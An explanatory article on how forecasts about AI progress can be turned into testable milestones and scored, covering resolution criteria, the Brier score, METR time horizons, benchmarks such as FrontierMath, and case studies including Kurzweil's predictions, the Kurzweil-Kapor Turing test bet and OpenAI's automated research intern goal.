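# Testable milestones for AI progress and how predictions are scored against them

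## What makes a milestone testable

An AI milestone is a described state of AI ability or impact whose arrival someone can date, such as a program beating the world chess champion or passing a given exam. Forecasts about artificial intelligence usually pair a milestone with a time, such as human-level AI within ten years or a machine mathematician by 2030. Many of these forecasts can never turn out right or wrong because the forecasters did not state what would count. The remedy, which forecasters call operationalization, is to rewrite a vague claim as one that an agreed observation can settle. Resolving a forecasting question means declaring its outcome under written conditions, called resolution criteria.

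Many people have claimed, in some form, that AI will soon do a software engineer's job, and this section uses that claim as its example.

### Two futures that fit one claim

A claim made in 2026 that AI will "soon" transform software engineering is unfalsifiable, because no outcome would count against it. If software companies have let most of their engineers go by 2030 and AI systems take requests straight from customers, the person who made the claim can call it a success. They can also call it a success if AI writes nearly every line of code but companies employ more engineers than before to decide what to build, check the result and answer for it when it breaks. If neither happens, they can say the claim hasn't come true yet, because "soon" has no end date.

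This problem already affects how people read current results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's coding agents (AI systems that carry out many-step work with software tools) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%. It also describes humans as "still central" to AI development. An optimist could conclude that AI already does about half the job, while a sceptic could conclude that humans still do it. More data from OpenAI would not settle the disagreement, because it is about what "do" means rather than about the facts.

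When a milestone is ambiguous, a forecast's score can depend on how the grader interprets it. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gave the software claim 80%. A grader who looks at who writes the code declares a yes, and the forecaster scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. A grader who looks at who still has a job declares a no, and the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, sixteen times as high. Someone who knows nothing and answers 50% to every question would score 0.25, which is better than the forecaster does under the second grader.

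Vagueness also breaks the property that makes the Brier score worth using. Let *p* be the probability that a forecaster believes and *q* the one they state. Their expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is zero only when *q* = *p*. The rule is designed this way so that forecasters do best by reporting what they believe, as Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose Good Judgment Project won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, explained in *Edge Master Class 2015*. But an author who can decide afterwards how to read the milestone will always decide that it was met. That author's best forecast is 100%, whatever they believe, and it earns a perfect score of 0.

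Even an undisputed score on one question is weak evidence of skill. Well-calibrated forecasters, whose stated probabilities match how often events happen, will still see about one in five of their 80% forecasts fail. Calibration alone also doesn't guarantee a good score. A calibrated forecaster who only ever says 60% or 40% averages a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Telling good forecasters from lucky ones takes many questions, and nobody can score many questions if each one ends in an argument about what the words meant.

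### The clairvoyant

Decision analysts had a test for this long before AI forecasting became popular. In *Decision Analysis*, Ronald Howard (1988) asked of any event in a model whether a clairvoyant could say if it had occurred. The clairvoyant has access to all future newspapers and the readings of all physical devices. In later teaching, Howard added that the clairvoyant knows everything measurable but has no judgment, and this condition matters most. The clairvoyant could look up how many engineers Google employs in 2030 and how many lines of code they typed, but could not decide whether AI "does their job" without asking what you meant, so that question fails the test.

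Tetlock popularized the idea among forecasters as the clairvoyance test. Ordinary-looking questions often fail it. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide for users of the company's forecasting software, gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" Waymo runs driverless taxis, and "expand" could mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, which happen months apart.

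A milestone must pass the test, but questions about trivia pass it easily. Tetlock described a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Policymakers want to know whether the eurozone is stable, but tournaments can only score narrower questions, such as the yield on Spanish bonds, from which policymakers learn very little on its own. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a paper on forecasting catastrophes, adds that the questions most useful to policy may take decades to resolve rigorously, by which point the answers are no help. Tetlock proposed asking clusters of small questions, each of which shifts the odds on the large one a little.

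The political scientist Allan Dafoe described a good indicator in terms of probability. If E is an important event and Y is an indicator that forecasters can observe, P(Y given E) should be close to 1, so that Y appears when E happens, and P(not Y given not E) should also be close to 1, so that Y stays absent when E doesn't happen. As a hypothetical example, if E has a 20% chance, and Y appears in 90% of cases where E happens and 10% of cases where it doesn't, seeing Y raises the probability of E from 20% to 69%. If Y instead appears in 40% of the cases without E, because there is an easy way to produce it, seeing Y raises the probability only to 36%. The criteria for Y may be perfectly clear in both examples, but Y is much weaker evidence of E in the second.

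### From the claim to a question

Rewriting the software claim means making a series of choices, and each of them could reasonably go another way.

"AI" could mean a model anyone can buy, a model a company keeps private, or a model with its scaffold (the software that gives it tools and runs it step by step). The example question counts any system on public sale, including its scaffold, so that outsiders can check the result. A forecaster worried about private models needs a different wording.

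The task is harder to specify because a job differs from a task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the research nonprofit METR publishes its measurements of AI agents, warns against equating the two. Most jobs involve other people and kinds of success that no program can score, and an employee knows the code base better than a newly hired contractor does. So the question should use requests that staff engineers at real companies have already handled, in code they knew well.

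A testable milestone also specifies the level of performance required and who or what grades it. METR found that agents do substantially worse when they are scored on the whole piece of work than when they are scored by automatic checks. A question that uses automatic checks could therefore resolve yes well before one that uses human reviewers, even though both might have the same headline. Here the companies' own reviewers will grade the work without knowing who wrote it, and the bar will be the acceptance rate for work by the companies' engineers.

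A milestone also needs limits on human help and cost. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that a team of AI agents built for mathematicians solved 23 of 48 problems on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test made by the research group Epoch AI. The score was a new high, and Epoch entered the problems itself. But the system's developers had placed no limit on the number of model calls or on tokens, the small pieces of text by which providers measure use. Whether the score is comparable with one from a capped run depends on whether the forecaster wanted to know what AI can do at any price or what it can do affordably. Our question will forbid human help and cap the cost at the engineer's pay for the same request.

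A milestone is testable only if the evidence needed to judge it will exist. In late 2025 Good Judgment, the firm that carries on Tetlock's project, had four leading chatbots draft forecasting questions about the war in Ukraine. Adler (2025), the firm's head of question writing, describes flaws in their questions in *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions*. Gemini's questions required exact casualty counts, which nobody has, and named deciding sources in ways that could conflict. Claude set a 50% threshold for changes in sanctions without a method for quantifying sanctions. Human question writers make these mistakes too.

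That leaves a judge, a deadline and a plan for the day the test disappears. Somebody has to read the evidence and declare the outcome, and the criteria should name them beforehand. The deadline must apply to something definite, because a laboratory may run a test in December and publish it in March. And perhaps nobody will run the test at all, in which case the criteria can hand the decision to experts or tell the judge to annul the question, that is, to cancel it without scoring anyone. With all the choices made, the claim reads:

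> By 31 December 2029, will an AI system on public sale match staff software engineers on 200 requests drawn at random from the finished work of ten companies? Each request must have taken an engineer one to five working days. The system matches the engineers if the companies' reviewers, without knowing who wrote each solution, accept at least as many of its solutions as of the engineers'. It gets the same text and code as the engineer did, no human help, and a budget per request no larger than the engineer's pay. The test must take place by the deadline, and a report with the result for every request must appear by 31 March 2030. The platform hosting the question judges the report. If nobody runs the test, three experts named in advance decide by majority whether it is at least 95% likely that a system on sale at the deadline would have passed. If fewer than three are available, the platform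 annuls the question.

The testable version is much longer than "AI will soon do a software engineer's job", and it leaves out employment. Someone concerned about layoffs would need a separate question, settled with labour statistics. Working out which of the two questions one meant to ask is probably the most useful part of the exercise.

### How written criteria go wrong

Long criteria can still fail. In 2019 a project called Parallel Forecast published the AI Forecasting Dictionary, a set of shared definitions for people who write questions about AI. Its page *Best practices for question writing* describes six ways a question can fail, with examples.

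Ambiguity, where a term has several meanings, is the familiar problem. The page's examples are "hardcoded knowledge" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which has no agreed definition. A writer can avoid this problem by replacing the term with something observable, as the forecasting site Metaculus did with lists of tests in its questions on general AI.

An underspecified milestone has criteria that don't cover some possible outcomes, even if every word is clear. Suppose a question resolves yes if a reputable journal article reports that commercial speech recognition makes fewer transcription errors than people do. If an article reports that the software makes fewer errors in some domains but more in most others, the criteria don't specify how the judge should resolve the question.

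A resolution is spurious when the criteria work as written but the answer is useless. The Good Judgment Project once asked about a deadly incident in the South China Sea, where several states have rival claims. An adapted version of that question would have resolved yes if a battleship had accidentally run over a fishing boat. Likewise, "Will an AI lab have been nationalized by 2024?" would resolve yes if the US government took over Ford to rescue car manufacturing, because Ford has a research division for self-driving cars. In Dafoe's notation, these are cases of Y without E.

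A subtler problem is the trivial pathway, where the outcome depends mainly on something other than what the question was meant to measure. A forecaster who has to date the first superhuman player of the video game Angry Birds might study how hard the game's physics is for a machine. But few people enter the annual contest, so the date depends mostly on whether somebody with money and skill takes an interest. Similarly, the answer to a question about how efficiently the best program would learn the game Dota 2 by 2020 depended on whether OpenAI would build a new one. Trivial pathways can also hide real progress. Someone who predicted in 2000 that a program trained only by playing itself would be superhuman at Othello by 2020 was very likely right about the technology, but strictly speaking the forecast failed because nobody had bothered to build one. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*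 (Gil, 2021) treats this as a loss of effort, because a question's wording can draw forecasters' work away from what the asker wanted to know.

A badly set threshold can also make a question uninformative. The date by which machines can do 100% of jobs may be far later than the date for 99.999%, because a few odd occupations, such as underwater basket weaving in the page's example, are hard to automate for uninteresting reasons. Asking whether world investment in AI research would stay under $100 trillion in 2020 was pointless, since everyone knew the answer. Dafoe wanted most near-term questions to avoid probabilities below 1% for the same reason. Cost limits need as much care. The jobs example allows a machine to cost up to 10,000 times as much as the employee, which comes to $1.5 billion for an engineer on $150,000 a year. Meeting that limit would not show whether an employer could afford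 to use the machine.

The last failure occurs when a question can be scored under only one of its outcomes. A forecaster who believes there is a 10% chance that the world will end in 2024 still gets the best score by answering 1%, or whatever minimum the platform permits, because forecasts are scored only if the world survives. Reporting one's true probability is the best strategy under the Brier score only when every possible outcome would be scored.

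### The expert-council clause

The Dictionary's authors had a repair for some of this, and they showed it on a question about school mathematics: by 2021, will a neural model reach at least 70% on a high-school maths exam? The exam was a set of problems from a 2019 paper by the AI company DeepMind. In its plain form the question was exposed to trivial pathways, because researchers might lose interest in that set of problems. The authors rewrote it to resolve yes on any one of these grounds:

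- a credible report appears of a neural model scoring at least 70% on the DeepMind problems;
- a council of experts judges it 95% likely that a competent laboratory could build such a model if it tried;
- a neural model achieves a result on another benchmark that the council judges, with 95% confidence, to be equally impressive.

Having the council judge what a laboratory could do solves the Othello problem, in which an ability exists but nobody has demonstrated it. The clause about another benchmark covers the case where the field moves to a new test. The authors rated the result highly robust but acknowledged one weakness. A program may top a benchmark partly because its makers tuned it to that benchmark, and the milestone would still count as met under the clause about a reported score.

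Using a council also has drawbacks. Forecasters have to predict what some experts will think, and the 95% bar means that a council that is 85% sure gives the same "no" as one that is certain of failure. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a long list commissioned by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, relies heavily on a "resolution council" for quantities that no public source reports, such as the computing power behind the largest training run. The list also expresses doubts about some of these uses. For a question on how much extinction risk a given training run carries, it notes that a council might know no more than the forecasters, which would defeat the purpose of having one. Tetlock was more relaxed about expert opinion, and suggested asking forecasters to predict whether a panel on Russia would find the country more aggressive at the end of 2016 than in 2015. He thought the verdict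 would be obvious in many cases. That seems right for large changes, but near misses cause disputes.

### What can settle a question

Councils are one option among several. The table sets out the usual ones.

| What settles it | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Anyone can compare a number with a threshold | The developer may have trained on the problems, or the maintainers may change them |
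| Public event, such as a medal or a product launch | Many independent witnesses | May happen, or fail to happen, for reasons unrelated to ability |
| Named judge | Can rule on cases that nobody foresaw | One person's leanings decide the outcome |
| Panel vote | No single member's quirks decide | Slow to convene, and forecasters end up predicting the panel |
| Developer's statement | Covers systems and data that outsiders cannot see | The developer has a stake in the answer and chooses what to publish |

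People often combine them. For instance, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on a list of tasks and provided for judges.

Developers' statements deserve the most suspicion, and an outside audit only partly removes it. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusual access to the company's internal data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions but little of the evidence behind them, and it noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A forecaster who uses such a report to resolve a question has to accept a conclusion they can't check.

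### Benchmarks that recur in AI forecasts

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Five of them come up again and again in forecasts:

- MMLU consists of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, with four options each.
- MATH has 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions.
- APPS has 10,000 programming problems at introductory, interview and competition level; a program passes if it gives the right output on test cases.
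- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source software projects, which human engineers screened for fairness. The AI must change the code so that the project's tests pass.
- FrontierMath contains original, research-level mathematics problems; Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) counts 300 in its first three tiers, some of which take experts days.

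FrontierMath also shows how a benchmark can change after a forecast is made. When Epoch AI launched it in November 2024, every model scored under 2%. Epoch released a second version in June 2026, after an audit that found small but critical errors in 42% of the original problems, according to the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026). Scores rose for all models on the corrected set of 338 problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on the first three tiers and 88% on the fourth. A 2025 forecast that AI would pass 80% by mid-2026 might resolve differently depending on which version counted, and a question written in 2025 could hardly have specified the version.

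A careful question would also state whether a score counts if the developer has seen the problems. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning in language models, recounts that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had nearly all the problems and solutions, while Epoch held back 50 problems for independent testing. Both organizations said that a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems. OpenAI's access does not necessarily mean that its scores were wrong.

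### METR's time horizon

The time horizon takes a different approach, and measures AI in units of human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it as the length of task, by the time a skilled human needs, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR pays professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and times them. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is

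*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the human time for a task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, since the formula gives one half when *t* = *h*. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve crosses 80%. With β = 1, for illustration, it is a quarter of *h*, so an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of thirty minutes.

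Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and was around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. By May 2026, METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

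Forecasters like the measure because it gives one number with an intuitive unit, but that number is easy to misread. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time the tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they finish. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length and can hide large differences between them. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. Horizons also depend on the kind of work. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

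The same multiple of human time can represent different increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extends a trend from this flat stretch may expect too much progress beyond it.

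The margin of error is the most awkward part for anyone writing resolution criteria. METR put it at roughly a factor of two in each direction historically, and worse for recent models. Even at a factor of two, a model with a measured horizon of 15 hours might have a true horizon anywhere between 7.5 and 30 hours, so the measurement can't establish whether the model has passed 20 hours. A question with a 20-hour threshold therefore needs a rule that it resolves by METR's central estimate, on a named version of the task set, as published on a given day.

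## Predictions published without a stated test

Few published predictions about AI state a threshold, a deadline and who will judge the result. People grade them anyway when the date arrives, and the grade can depend more on who assigns it than on what the technology can do.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes life in 2009, 2019 and later years. He dated his predictions but wrote them in the present tense, as reports from the future, and used phrases such as "widely available" and "rarely an issue" where a scorable forecast would have a number.

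Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, recruited volunteers to grade 172 of Ray Kurzweil's statements about 2009 as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong reported the grades of nine people who volunteered directly and of a separate group on Youtopia, a site that rewarded volunteers with points. He repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 graders. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the totals. The table compares these grades with Kurzweil's own. The volunteers could not decide on most of the remaining statements.

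| Grader | Statements | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil on 2009, one tally | 108 | 94% | at most 6% |
| Kurzweil on 2009, another tally | 147 | 86% | at most 14% |
| Armstrong alone on 2009 | 10, picked at random | 50% | 40% |
| Nine volunteers on 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers on 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers on 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

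Kurzweil and the Youtopia volunteers both judged his predictions for the same year, but he called about three times as large a share correct. They also disagreed on how many predictions there were, and splitting sentences differently can change a forecaster's record. For example, Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, which makes one success in two. But the second part was hardly a prediction, and a grader who treated the whole sentence as a single forecast would probably call it wrong.

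The graders of the 2019 predictions also disagreed with each other. They graded each statement from 1 (true) to 5 (false), and the standard deviation of the grades for a statement averaged 0.97. It would be 0 if everybody agreed and 2 if half the graders chose true and half chose false. They were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they marked false, including one that a convincing virtual sense of touch would be widely available. Even the statement with the average grade closest to true, that a human underclass would still be an issue, was not unanimous. The standard deviation was highest, at 1.7, for a statement that computing was so common that a student without a computer rarely had a problem. The graders had to decide for themselves what "rarely" meant, so more facts about students would not have helped much.

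Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment", because even 30% correct is far better than chance for statements this specific. That may be right, but nobody knows what success rate chance would produce. Kurzweil gave no probabilities, so his predictions can't be given a Brier score, and no other forecaster graded the same list in 1999. The volunteers may also have been too harsh. Readers of Armstrong's results suggested that some graders might not know how far the newest technology had spread, or that Kurzweil might think it had spread further than it had.

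Some of Kurzweil's defenders say that he was right but early, and that a few years either way shouldn't count. That defence fits awkwardly with his own remarks about timing. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that he tells audiences technology businesses often fail because they get the timing wrong, even when they build what they intended. Grace periods also create disputes over what counts. In 2020 a pandemic moved much teaching and many meetings online, as Kurzweil had predicted for 2019, and a grader who allowed an extra year would have to decide whether to count that as a success.

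### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil made a prediction that other people could score. Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet him that no machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. Each man staked $10,000, with the winnings going to charity. They published their rules on Long Bets, a website for public wagers.

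The rules call for three human judges, one computer and three human foils, people who take the test alongside the computer. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. The computer then has to clear two bars:

- at least two of the three judges must mark it as human;
- when the judges rank the candidates from least to most human, its median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three foils.

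The ranking addresses a weakness in a simple vote. Unsure judges might mark everyone as human, and the computer would then pass the vote without having shown much. It would still fail the ranking if the judges found it the least convincing of the four.

The bet runs to the end of 2029. Kurzweil wins as soon as a machine passes under the agreed rules, and Kapor wins if none has by then. Claims that a machine has passed a looser test don't affect the bet. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes the "popular conception of the Turing test" as having gone "whooshing by", but that conception doesn't include the two-hour interviews or median rank that the bet's rules require.

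The rules also have a weakness. Somebody has to organize the sessions, and because companies train their chatbots to identify themselves as AI, somebody would also have to build or instruct one to pretend to be human. If nobody did, Kapor could win even if the ability existed. Still, Kurzweil and Kapor could argue in 2002 about whether the rules were fair, before either knew which side they would favour, while Kurzweil and his graders had to argue about fairness afterwards.

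### The State of AI Report

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field led by the investor Nathan Benaich, has a much better procedure than Kurzweil's. Each year the team publishes about ten predictions for the next twelve months, each of which should include a named event, a threshold and a deadline. A year later the team grades every prediction as a hit, a partial or a miss, with a one-line justification. They don't edit the wording after publication.

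Of the 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 that the team has graded, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count, or 57% with half credit for partials. A prediction with several conditions earns a partial when its direction was right but a condition failed. For example, the event might have been smaller than predicted, the trend might have appeared at a different company, or the number might have come close to the threshold without crossing it.

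How partials are counted matters more in some years than in others. Of the 59 predictions from 2018 to 2024, 8 were partials. Of the ten from 2025, the team graded 2 as hits, 5 as partials and 3 as misses. The success rate for 2025 is therefore 20% if only full hits count, 45% if partials get half credit and 70% if every partial counts as a hit. The team advises readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion", since it does the grading itself, and publishes its justifications so that outsiders can object.

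I would not read much into the breakdown by topic.

The team scores 75% on industry and 38% on geopolitics when partial hits get half credit, but the geopolitics figure comes from only four predictions, of which one was a hit, one was a partial hit and two were misses.

The 48% is hard to interpret because the team didn't state a probability for each prediction. The team reasonably argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison, since most of its predictions concern unlikely events and anyone could score well by predicting that nothing unusual will happen. But getting about half of them right is superb if the events looked 20% likely when the team chose them, and poor if they looked 70% likely. Stating the probabilities would resolve this and add only one number per line.

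The team judges the timing of its own predictions more strictly than Kurzweil's defenders judge his. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. It graded this a miss in 2019, although chips were at the centre of US export controls by 2022. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model. It graded this a miss too, though it later came true.

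### What "AGI 2027" would need

In October 2026 the team added nine predictions for the following year, including one labeled "AGI 2027". The label alone doesn't meet the team's standard for a prediction, because readers can't tell from it whose definition of AGI applies.

A forecast's grade could easily depend on which definition is used. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* collects forecasts that define the term very differently. David Patterson meant AI that can do all jobs. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, meant AI that can replace people in most jobs at a lower cost, with jobs weighted by how much power they carry. The programmer Victor Taelin meant an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant (software that checks each step) as well as he does. A program that only proves theorems could meet Taelin's definition without meeting either of the others.

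The date is also ambiguous. "2027" might mean any time in that calendar year, but the team grades its predictions in the next autumn's report, so a system that appeared in November 2027 would fall within the predicted year but after the grading.

Partial credit causes a worse problem. A threshold that AI approached but did not cross can earn a partial, and AI is very unlikely to end 2027 further from AGI than it began. Unless the team rules out partials for this prediction, it can probably award itself half a point whatever happens. One gradable version would be:

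> By 30 September 2027, will a single AI system on public sale match experienced professionals on at least 90 of 100 tasks? Three economists, whom the State of AI team names in advance, draw the tasks at random from jobs that people can do entirely at a computer. Each task takes a professional between one hour and one week. The system matches the professional on a task if people who normally pay for such work rate its result at least as highly, without knowing who produced each result. The system gets no human help and may cost no more than the professional. The economists publish every rating by the deadline. The prediction can't earn partial credit, and the team annuls it if the economists don't complete the test.

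Many people would object that this isn't AGI, since it leaves out physical work and jobs that take months to do well. But they could object before the result was known, and the team could change the test or the label. An easier option is to predict that a company will announce AGI, as the journalist Kevin Roose did for 2026 or 2027 in one of the forecasts that Taylor collected. Anybody could grade that prediction from a press release, but it would mostly measure what companies want to announce.

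### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI's targets matter more than most predictions because OpenAI also builds the systems. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two internal goals in a post that Kellogg (2025) reproduced in *Bluesky Thread*. OpenAI wanted an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips that run AI models), and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman added that the company might "totally fail". *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research* (2025) records a similar warning, from the livestream that introduced the goals, that the dates could be completely wrong.

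OpenAI stated deadlines but did not specify a success rate, a set of tasks or an outside judge. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025) reported that Altman, when asked about AGI, called the term overloaded and said that OpenAI would build an automated researcher and "define what that means".

In March 2026, before the deadline, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, roughly defined the intern as a system to which people could delegate tasks that would take a person a few days (*OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, MIT Technology Review, 2026). On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It now defined the intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks" while people direct it, and the definition covered some work that would keep an experienced person busy for several days.

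The September definition is easier to meet than Pachocki's because it limits the tasks to well-defined ones and allows human direction. In OpenAI's defence, human interns also get well-defined tasks and a supervisor. The larger problem is that the definition uses the word "can" without a success rate, so a system that finishes one three-day task in fifty could arguably meet it. The announcement also gives no figure for the GPUs that Altman had mentioned. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result.

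Much of OpenAI's evidence concerned how heavily its researchers use agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at list prices, and agents across the research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) noted that this second figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Researchers were also running more experiments, though OpenAI acknowledged that its computing power had grown too. An internal channel for technical help had fewer posts, and one team had stopped holding office hours.

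The evidence closest to the definition was success rates on real requests. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded, leaving out cases where the outcome was unclear. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had needed at least one human intervention. Eight hours is a single working day, and OpenAI's definition was about tasks that take a few days, which its discussion of the results did not cover.

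OpenAI's October success rates for agents working alone make a rough estimate possible. Treat the 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks as the rate at three hours, and the 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks as the rate at six. METR's time-horizon curve then fits both points with a 50% horizon *h* of about 2.4 hours and a slope β of about 0.66. For a task of three eight-hour days, the curve gives

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (24/2.4)^0.66) ≈ 0.18.

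The same curve reaches 80% success only for tasks under 20 minutes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimated 16 minutes from OpenAI's data, after adjusting upward for ambiguous or impossible requests.

The 18% estimate comes from a curve based on only two points, so it might be well off. It also describes agents working alone, while OpenAI's definition allows human direction, which would raise the success rate by an unknown amount. With those caveats, whether OpenAI met its goal depends on how often the intern must succeed, which OpenAI didn't specify. If the intern must sometimes complete a task of a few days, OpenAI very likely met its goal. If it must usually do so without help, OpenAI probably hadn't met the goal even in October. If it must usually do so with a supervisor's help, the published figures aren't enough to tell.

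Success rates also depend on the kind of task. OpenAI reported rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so the average depends on the mix of tasks researchers choose. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's warning that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. If researchers learn which tasks agents do well and delegate more of those, the average rises without any change in the model. A test with a fixed sample of tasks would avoid this.

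Another way to judge the claim is to ask whether researchers would choose the model over a human. In July 2026 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*. In a later internal poll that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer equipped with a 2024 model. These are OpenAI employees, and 28 is a small sample. But preference over a human intern is arguably closer than any of the usage figures to what most people understood by the original goal. OpenAI could have made that goal testable by announcing such a poll, with a pass mark, in October 2025.

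### What a narrow test would miss

There is a reasonable case for leaving a goal like this without a stated test. Much of research consists of choosing questions, noticing that an approach is hopeless and deciding what a strange result means, and success at these is hard to check automatically. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that this is why most tests of AI research ability cover narrow tasks with verifiable answers. If OpenAI had tied its 2025 goal to one of those tests, it might have met the goal with a system that wasn't useful as an intern.

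A number can also make a prediction worse if it measures the wrong thing. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor graded this "false in the relevant sense" and added that the number of lines, for example, was not a relevant measure. A strict count of lines might have produced a different but uninformative verdict, because a program can generate a lot of code that nobody needs. Taylor's judgment may be debatable, but it addresses how much of programmers' work AI would take over, which is what readers wanted to know from the prediction.

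An exact milestone can stop being interesting before its deadline, as the Turing test shows. When Kurzweil and Kapor made their bet in 2002, it seemed likely that a machine would pass the test only around the time of enormous changes in the world. In 2025, OpenAI observed that the popular version of the test had been passed and little had changed. The bet will have a clear winner, but the result may tell Kurzweil and Kapor less about machine intelligence than they expected. Kurzweil's vaguer predictions about speech recognition and translation were arguably more informative about how people would come to use computers, even if the technology was late.

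A forecaster can still test a prediction that uses a broad concept by naming in advance who will judge whether it applies. The study behind AI as Normal Technology's article did roughly that. Its researchers gave AI agents the main research question from each of two unpublished AI papers, along with thousands of dollars of computing and six days. The teams behind those papers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them on the basis of poor or synthetic data, and they responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

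Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The result also has little bearing on OpenAI's intern, which only has to handle well-defined tasks. It is much more relevant to the 2028 goal, which Harvey (2025) described in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* as an AI that conducts original research from start to finish. In September 2026 OpenAI described a researcher that works "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment. The two descriptions are compatible, but neither specifies how much a supervisor may contribute before the work stops being automated.

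Recent experience at OpenAI suggests this will be hard to work out afterwards. Infobae reports that the company's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

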